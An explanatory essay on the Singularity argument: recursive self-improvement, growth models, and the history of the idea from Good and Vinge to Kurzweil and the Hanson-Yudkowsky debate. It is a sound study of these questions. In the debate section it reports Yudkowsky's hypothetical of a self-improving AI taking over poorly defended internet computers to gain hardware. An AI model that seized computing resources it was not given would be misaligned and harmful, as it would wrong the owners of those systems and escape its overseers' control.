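# The Singularity argument: self-improving AI, sudden jumps in capability, and what the idea is good for

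## What the Singularity argument claims, and how growth is described

The Singularity argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve AI will cause a fast, decisive break in history. Better AI systems would do better AI research, which would produce still better systems, and machines would soon far surpass the people who built the first ones. The statistician I. J. Good described the core idea in a 1965 paper. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value.

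In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity had arrived. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity was here, in a lecture he reprinted that October in *Import AI 477* (2026). ABC News explained the word as a threshold past which the technology can improve itself, while Clark meant a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology as a whole.

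The argument contains four claims:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. The resulting feedback loop is strong enough to speed itself up.
3. AI capability therefore jumps far ahead within months or a few years.
4. This jump is where the important changes in the world begin.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false. Clark's lecture shows how easy they are to confuse. He reported that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, which is evidence that AI helps to make AI. He also listed work by AI systems in mathematics, biology and robotics, which is evidence of what the systems can now do. Neither shows whether improvements in AI are speeding up further improvements, which a forecast of ever faster progress requires.

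### AI that helps to build AI, and the trouble with "RSI"

There is no longer any serious doubt that AI can improve AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Even with a large gain, progress can still slow down. If each new system halves the labour that an improvement would otherwise need, but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, researchers will advance faster than they would without the AI but more slowly each year.

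Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger possibility that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They make a rough calculation and find that the present loop falls short of this. They measure capability on an index that combines many standard tests. In their model, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the recent gain at about 9% per point, based on a staff survey whose answers they consider too high. They also think the effect is growing, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

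Much of the public discussion uses a different term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), which causes a good deal of confusion. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguished several ways people use it. All of them involve some feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for AI that needs no people to develop its successor, or for feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth.

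*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the broadest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), which counts any feedback. It covers cases where people still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and gains that soon taper off. By this definition, RSI has been under way for years. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

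Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote. The definition doesn't specify how fast the work goes.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets the strictest test for runaway growth. The self-improvement loop must be closed, each model must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert thinks AI self-improvement is real but does not amount to runaway growth. He argues that thousands of similar AI agents tend to produce similar ideas, and that the best human researchers and the computing time they can get still limit the whole effort. He bases this judgement on his experience training models and does not estimate how large the efficiency losses are.

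The claim that RSI has begun may therefore be obvious, or it may describe an enormous event. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a small example of a shift from the first meaning to the second. Anthropic had promised more information about how AI tools had sped up its work, and ideas about what potential RSI would imply. Axios described this as a promise to tell the public "when the machine starts building itself".

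Full automation and runaway growth are also separate, though writers often treat one as proof of the other. A company could hand all of its AI research to machines and still see progress slow, because the remaining ideas were harder to find or there were too few chips to test them on. Progress could also speed up while people still chose the research directions. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI *could* do as well as people at the same cost from research that companies have handed over to it, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people employed in work that machines can do.

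In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement (RSI). In weak RSI, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework. In strong RSI, it gets better at improving itself. They find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong RSI. They also define RSI as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process and a singularity as the end state. These definitions assume that RSI leads to an explosion, which is disputed, since the mechanism can operate without producing one.

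Cunningham (2026) argues in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the problem extends well beyond one term. He surveys more than two dozen publications since 1965 and finds that most of the terms were introduced in one publication and never appeared in another. The METR researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is. Outside technical use, RSI still works in its broad sense of AI helping to make better AI, which then contributes more, however much of the work people still do. This definition leaves open whether the loop accelerates, which has to be settled by measurement.

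### Three kinds of growth

"Speeding up" also has several meanings, which a small example can distinguish. Suppose some measure of AI capability, A, is 1 today and rises at a speed of dA/dt. If A grows continuously at 10% a year, then dA/dt = 0.1 × A, and after ten years A is about 2.7. This is exponential growth, in which the yearly gain gets larger but the percentage stays the same.

If a more capable AI also raises the percentage growth rate, so that dA/dt = 0.1 × A², the rate is 10% a year when A is 1, 20% when A is 2 and 40% when A is 4. A reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three-quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the equation gives no finite value at year ten. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

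Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is super-exponential, and growth to a finite-time singularity is its extreme form. The two are easy to confuse because economists usually write such models as dA/dt = k × A^r, where k sets the pace and r the strength of the feedback. Here r = 1 gives exponential growth and any r above 1 gives a singularity, so the formula cannot describe super-exponential growth without one. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, that is a feature of the formula, and other equations allow such growth. One of them, fitted to the same starting point, is dA/dt = 0.1 × A × (1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm. Its growth rate rises for ever, but A never becomes infinite.

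| Years from now | Exponential: 0.1 × A | Super-exponential, no singularity: 0.1 × A × (1 + ln A) | Finite-time singularity: 0.1 × A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | no finite value |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | – |

All three curves start out growing at 10% a year. For the first five years, an observer with imperfect data would struggle to tell the two faster ones apart, but only one of them reaches infinity in a finite time. To find out whether an equation does this, one adds up the time needed for each small gain from today's level to infinity. The total is ten years for the A² equation and infinite for the equation in the middle column.

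Real feedback loops also run in rounds. Researchers and their AI systems build a model, then use it to help build the next one. The time each round takes is the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, even a single day, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so capability on that date is finite however much each round adds. By this reasoning, a strong feedback loop ordinarily produces super-exponential growth without a singularity. A singularity would require generation times that shrink towards zero.

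Hardly anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model with a singularity can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the real curve before physical or practical limits flatten it into an S shape. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that people commonly say "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid rise in AI capability, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues define even an "intelligence explosion" as capability going to infinity in finite time, but most authors mean only a very large and rapid rise driven by RSI.

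The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of equation, and a claim that AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially means little without a stated scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, so it is also correct to say that the programs have improved exponentially in those odds.

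The shapes of these curves don't determine how soon anything happens. In the last column of the table, growth accelerates from the first day, but A still takes five years to double. So a loop that starts slowly can speed itself up without producing a jump within months or a few years. The acceleration can also end. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and is then held back by the parts it cannot improve. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, reducing one step's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, if the code that runs a model's calculations on its chips already achieves half of the possible speed, further improvements can at most double it.

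Fast progress can also come from outside the self-improvement loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, meaning that the same capability takes a third of the computing power. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold annual increase in what they call effective compute. At that constant rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. A few years of very fast progress are therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Stronger evidence would be a rise in the rate of progress that growth in money, chips and staff could not explain.

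### Capability, output and the way people live

The remaining claim is that the important changes begin with a jump in capability. Judging this claim depends on which changes one measures. Tests of AI systems measure what those systems can do, and national accounts measure what the economy produces. Changes in how people live and are governed appear elsewhere, in their work and health, in the law and in who holds power. Different definitions of the Singularity refer to each of these three kinds of change. The writer Vernor Vinge meant a point at which "a new reality rules", a phrase Cunningham quotes, while the economist William Nordhaus set the threshold at economic growth above 20% a year. Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a singularity has occurred.

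A jump in capability may occur only in work that machines can easily check, such as writing code or proving theorems, while most of the economy depends on messier tasks. Even where the new systems are useful, firms and governments need time to adopt them, reorganise work around them and change their rules.

Cunningham and colleagues model the narrow case by splitting capability into two kinds. One helps to find better algorithms and the other produces economic value, and only the first has to feed back for AI research to accelerate. AI could then solve old mathematical puzzles while progress stays slow in less self-contained fields. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field, though they allow that a narrow system might discover methods that carry over to everything else, such as ways to learn from far fewer examples.

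The world could also change a great deal without any jump. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but expects major changes even if it does and today's systems only spread. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about cost. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Almost anyone could then do work that only a few organisations can afford now, even with no advance at the frontier. If capability keeps accelerating, Genewein and colleagues expect a series of changes across many areas of science and technology rather than a single large step.

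The case for treating the jump as special rests on its speed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an acceleration could compress generations of progress into a short period, too fast for regulators and courts to keep up and with less time to put safeguards in place. A company or government only slightly ahead at the start could end up with far greater capabilities than any rival. These effects could matter a great deal before they showed up in economic output figures. But they depend on the acceleration being both strong and quick, and evidence that AI writes most of a company's code cannot establish either.

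## 1958 to 2007: from the "intelligence explosion" to Kurzweil's forecasts

The word "singularity" entered this subject through a memoir of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the digital computer who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memoir, *John von Neumann*, for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

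That one sentence is Ulam's whole account of the conversation. Just before it, he quoted von Neumann directly on another subject, but he put no quotation marks around the remark about the singularity, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. Ulam (1957) also wrote to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that he had rushed the first draft to meet a deadline. Ulam's sentence is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

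Von Neumann did think about machines that build machines, in separate work on what he called automata. As Zhang and colleagues recount, he was puzzled that machines make things simpler than themselves while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He proposed a critical size below which each automaton can only build a simpler one, and above which the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself. He never defined this kind of complexity precisely, and Ulam does not link it to the singularity in his sentence.

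### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good applied the idea of an explosion to artificial intelligence in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He expected the change to be sudden because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size. The world would then go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

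Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a little more, that of a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, meaning progress far faster than any before.

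By 1965 the explosion was one of intelligence itself. Good had finished a first draft of this better-known paper in April 1963, according to a note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Good opened it with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person.
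2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

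Step 3 is fairly strong. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, then a designer better than people should be able to improve on it. Step 4, which Good called unquestionable, is weaker because it assumes that returns do not diminish. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. If each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the next scores are 115 and 117.5, and they never reach 120. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but there is no intelligence explosion.

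Good had considered such limits in his 1962 essay. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but gave little argument for this. An associate editor of the book objected, in square brackets, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress.

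His dates were wrong. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These errors suggest that he misjudged how hard it would be to build the first machine, but they aren't evidence about step 4, which concerns what happens once it exists.

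### Solomonoff and Moravec write down the loop

Good had described the loop only in words. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive reasoning, wrote equations for it. A simplified example, which is not from his article, shows the idea. Suppose AI programs do the research to improve the computer chips they run on, and need two years of work to double the chips' speed. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, and the one after that takes a quarter. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, so this is a finite-time singularity.

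Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a growing number of researchers instead of faster ones, and he included the money needed to buy them. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI computers, so in the first equation the community grows at the rate that this spending adds machines to it. In the second, the percentage growth of x is proportional to c. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, c is 2 and a doubling takes two years.

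Together the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because of the c², growth reaches infinity at a definite date for any positive amount of spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if the yearly budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. (An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

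He also gave dates. In 1985 he estimated that hardware with the power of one human brain cost about $10 million, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, the equations would reach infinity around 2036. The forecast assumed that someone would find a general theory of problem solving in time, which he thought could take one to fifty years.

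Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He did expect the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, which he thought would be shocking enough. He considered the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper the weakest part of the argument. Costs had fallen only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

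The four-year version depends heavily on what the model leaves out. If each doubling of chip speed requires twice as much research as the last, the harder problems exactly cancel the faster thinking. Every doubling then takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Manufacturing time also limits growth. If every new generation of chips takes six months to manufacture, however fast the researchers think, the doublings take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, then 9 months, approaching 6 months. Growth becomes very fast but never infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* later turned this point into a general result about generation time. Solomonoff's equations include money, but only for buying AI computers at a steady rate. They leave out the cost of new laboratories and of a more expensive chip plant for each generation.

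The roboticist Hans Moravec dealt with another simplification, the abrupt handover from human to machine researchers. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let people go on working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the power of its computers:

dW/dt = 1 + V

V = e^W

The 1 stands for human research and V for the machines' contribution. When V is tiny, knowledge grows steadily and computer power grows exponentially, as it had for decades. Computers gradually overtake people, and the curve bends up to a singularity. In the solution, the singularity comes only one doubling time, measured at the old human rate, after computers begin to contribute as much as people. That is two years if chips had been doubling in power every two years. Even when computers contribute only a tenth as much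 as people, the remaining time is about three and a half doublings, or seven years. An observer would have seen little more than the usual trend until shortly before the singularity.

Moravec called his second equation "surely too optimistic". It assumes that every discovery multiplies computer power by the same factor. This is plausible for independent advances, such as a better sorting method and a smaller transistor, whose benefits multiply. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If computer power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. There is still a singularity if knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, because total power then grows as the square of knowledge.

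Four years later, Moravec (2003) returned to the boundary between these cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He found that the singularity moves further away as the exponent in such models falls towards 1. If growth starts at 10% a year, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity a hundred years away, and 1.01 puts it a thousand years away. So a model can contain a singularity and still predict nothing dramatic in anyone's lifetime. He also found equations that grow faster than exponentially but never reach a singularity.

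In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a post to a mailing list that discussed the 1999 equations, Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant replied that a worse problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. That criticism was fair, because economists had long studied how inventions lead to further inventions and had data that could show how quickly returns diminish. Solomonoff and Moravec showed that a plausible feedback loop *could* produce runaway growth, but neither measured whether the real one would.

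### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Moravec named his equations after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who had popularised the term "singularity" in a magazine column in 1983. Vinge's own argument was different and did not need an equation for growth. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones. These minds would then drive progress, and people would not be able to foresee what they did. He wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded".

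Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways, and AI was only one of them. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The superhuman mind was what mattered to him, however it came about. He read Ulam's sentence as a description of normal progress, which without such minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He thought Good had captured the runaway growth of intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of that kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

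Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind would work like a human mind but much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively different. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Strong superhumanity matters most for his argument, since people could understand the conclusions of a fast human-like mind, given enough time.

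Vinge's evidence that the wall was approaching came from his fellow science fiction writers. They had once been able to set unimaginable futures millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable quite soon. This is weak evidence, because it shows what writers found hard to imagine, not what future minds would do. The claim is also too broad. A novice cannot predict a chess champion's next move but can confidently predict who will win. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee a superhuman mind's methods and still foresee some of the results. Vinge himself went on to describe minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at enormous speed. Solomonoff expected very intelligent machines to make the future more predictable, since they would have better models of society and more computing power.

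Vinge specified more carefully what would prove him wrong. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described what to expect if no Singularity was coming. If a single neuron did far more computing than most researchers believed, or if philosophical arguments against machine minds were right, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have some very powerful machines, and the period would probably seem like a golden age, but progress would end.

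### Kurzweil's trends and dates

By extending trends, the inventor Ray Kurzweil confidently made detailed forecasts past the arrival of superhuman machines, which Vinge had thought impossible. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He thought people expect the future to change about as fast as the recent past did because exponential growth looks like a straight line over a short stretch. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, instead of 100.

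This figure assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the ten decades of the century run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate, they add up to 20,460 years of progress at that starting rate. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on treating "progress" as a single quantity with a measurable rate. Chip speed and price have natural units, but measuring the overall rate of technical change requires someone to decide how much weight to give inventions as different as the transistor and the printing press.

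Kurzweil also thought that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, which makes his curve super-exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that growth rates would "still be finite" in strict mathematical terms, but so extreme that they would appear to rupture history to biological humans who had not enhanced themselves. He saw the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology, so those who took part in it might experience no rupture.

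Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He reaffirmed both in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and the publisher's description traces the 2029 forecast to his earlier books. Few of his colleagues in the field had predicted human-level AI so early. When the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave even odds of reaching it by some year between 2040 and 2050.

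At the end of 2026, both dates are still in the future. Altman and Clark announced that year that the singularity had arrived, nineteen years before Kurzweil's date, but they were not describing the merger he had in mind. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, that will be strong evidence that trends in computing are a good guide to when machines reach human abilities. It will be much weaker evidence for the 2045 forecast, because by then the people who produced the earlier trend may no longer be doing most of the research.

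### Yudkowsky separates the meanings

By the early 2000s, "singularity" could mean a rupture in history, a feedback loop, a limit to prediction or the top of an exponential curve. Both *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and Zhang and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with naming the feedback loop "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001. He was writing about "seed AI", a program that would begin with modest abilities and rewrite itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, he meant improvement in a system's *capacity to improve*, which is close to Yampolskiy's strong RSI and is what Good's step 4 requires.

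In 2007 Yudkowsky went on to divide talk of the Singularity into three schools, in a short essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He named them "accelerating change", the "event horizon" and the "intelligence explosion", and argued that each had a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claims support each other. Technology can speed up, it can one day produce minds smarter than ours, and those minds can help to build still smarter ones. The strong claims conflict:

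| | Accelerating change | Event horizon, or prediction horizon | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading advocate | Kurzweil | Vinge | Good |
| Source of the break | Technology as a whole | Any mind greater than a human one | Minds that design better minds |
| Pace after machines surpass people | Continues along the established curve | Faster, but nobody can say how | Jumps above the established curve |
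| Can people forecast what follows? | Yes, with dates | No | In part, including its speed |

A forecast of the world in 2045 that extends a curve past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts Vinge, who thought human models would stop working at that point. It also conflicts with Good's argument, because the curve shows what human researchers achieved, and there is no reason for it to keep its shape once much faster researchers take over.

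Kurzweil's reply to the second objection is that his trend already includes feedback, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Moravec's equation shows the weakness in this reply. The 1 in the equation represents the steady effort of people and produces the familiar exponential, but the curve changes shape when the machines' contribution outgrows that effort. Past feedback always passed through human minds, which did not get any faster. The length of Kurzweil's interval is not evidence either way. He allowed sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Solomonoff, who believed in the feedback loop, allowed about ten years from the first human-level machine to a population of machines that could match the computer science community, and eleven more before the explosion.

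Good and Vinge also make different claims about superhuman machines. Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about the speed of progress, so evidence about research productivity can count for or against it. Vinge's horizon is the point beyond which people can't predict the future. If the future after superhuman AI is strictly unknowable, nobody can justifiably forecast that progress will accelerate. A single superhuman mind that never improved itself could still act in ways nobody could predict, which would produce Vinge's horizon without Good's explosion.

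The three schools need different evidence. A century of falling computer prices supports Kurzweil's modest claim but does not show that machine researchers would set off an intelligence explosion, and a program that improves its own code is not evidence about whether people could predict its successors. Yudkowsky belonged to the third school. In late 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an intelligence explosion could start inside a single AI project. He later made the returns on reinvested intelligence the central question, which Good had passed over with the word "unquestionably".

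## 2008 to 2014: the dispute over whether one AI project could leap ahead

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself at enormous speed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

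Yudkowsky expected the rise in AI capability to be fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, with one system far outstripping everything around it. He later allowed that a two-year rise would still support his argument. Most critics disputed the speed, but Hanson mainly disputed the claim that one system would get so far ahead.

### Evolution, insight and a closed loop

Natural selection produced the human brain, and human brains design tools and scientific methods, but a better tool does not rewire its inventor's brain. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would be different, because each improvement would also improve the designer. He compared this to reinvesting a bond's interest instead of spending it. He thought past economic growth and Kurzweil's curves were poor guides to such a system, because human brains had set their pace.

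He also used evolution to argue that brains need not become ever harder to improve. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. The later stages of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. If improving brains did not become much harder for natural selection on the way to human intelligence, it would probably not become much harder for an intelligent designer just above that level. Yudkowsky added that human thinking has many visible flaws, such as clinging to silly ideas, and that correcting them would bring large gains.

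Hanson was unconvinced and replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without any idea how to make a car. The evolutionary evidence is also a single case, and we see it from the end of the one lineage in which the search succeeded.

Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases. If the average is 0.9994, the reaction shrinks to a quarter of 1% of its starting size after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.0006, the reaction grows about 400-fold. Gradual progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. His example of a stall was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It improved some of its own rules for finding rules, then stopped making progress.

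The comparison assumes that the multiplier stays fixed. If the easy improvements run out, a multiplier that starts above one will fall. People adding effort from outside can also keep a loop of improvements going when it would otherwise stop. Hanson made the related objection that dozens of factors in real economies speed one another up, and the combined result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

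Yudkowsky thought a sudden gain in computing power could also bring a weak self-improvement loop past the threshold. An AI that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or find a legal way to rent many computers. It would then have thousands of times as much hardware for every later improvement. He expected a further jump once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

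Yudkowsky argued that one project would keep these gains because AI systems could not easily share what they had learned. In 2008 nearly every ambitious project had its own design, and two programs that had each learned what an apple was would store the concept differently. A program could rewrite itself far more easily than it could sell the change to a program built differently. He also thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, which made it plausible for a small team to be the first to succeed.

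### Small innovations and leaky secrets

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve its tools, use them to make still better tools, and keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the analogy astonishing because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain. That is a fair point about how much each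 improvement helps produce the next, but it doesn't address Hanson's claim that the insights usually come from a large community.

In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Cities work well because of many interdependent details, so nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a perfect city and take over the world with the profits. He thought minds were similar and best improved gradually.

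Hanson accepted that some innovations had let one group displace all others. Early humans kept their advantage over chimpanzees because useful genes rarely cross between species. Farming and industry spread by imitation as well as displacement, so the pioneers gained less over their neighbours. Hanson expected AI to follow this later pattern. New technologies tend to start with many designs and then converge on a few, which makes improvements easier to copy.

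Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a mind has to know. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky called Cyc's knowledge fake and said he would not fear the program even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

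Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, made the case for a single project in economic terms. He considered emulations, which are working computer copies of individual human brains. Hanson expected these to arrive before hand-coded AI. Let s be the researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulation software, h the project's hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

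ds/dt = h × e(s)

The stock of research grows exponentially if e rises in proportion to s, and ten times the hardware then makes the growth rate ten times as high. The first project whose emulations cost less than human engineers would therefore have a strong reason to keep the emulations working on the next version. Hanson replied that the project would give up the revenue from renting them out, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that rivals would get far less research per dollar until they had the design too. The size of the lead then depends on how long the design stays secret, and neither had data on that.

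### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubted the idea of a single runaway machine, but he did not think change had to be slow. In work begun in 1998 and revised in 2000, he had modelled all of human economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

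The table gives the version Hanson preferred in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Foraging is what he called "hunting", broadly understood.

| Growth mode | Begins to dominate | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | within the next century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

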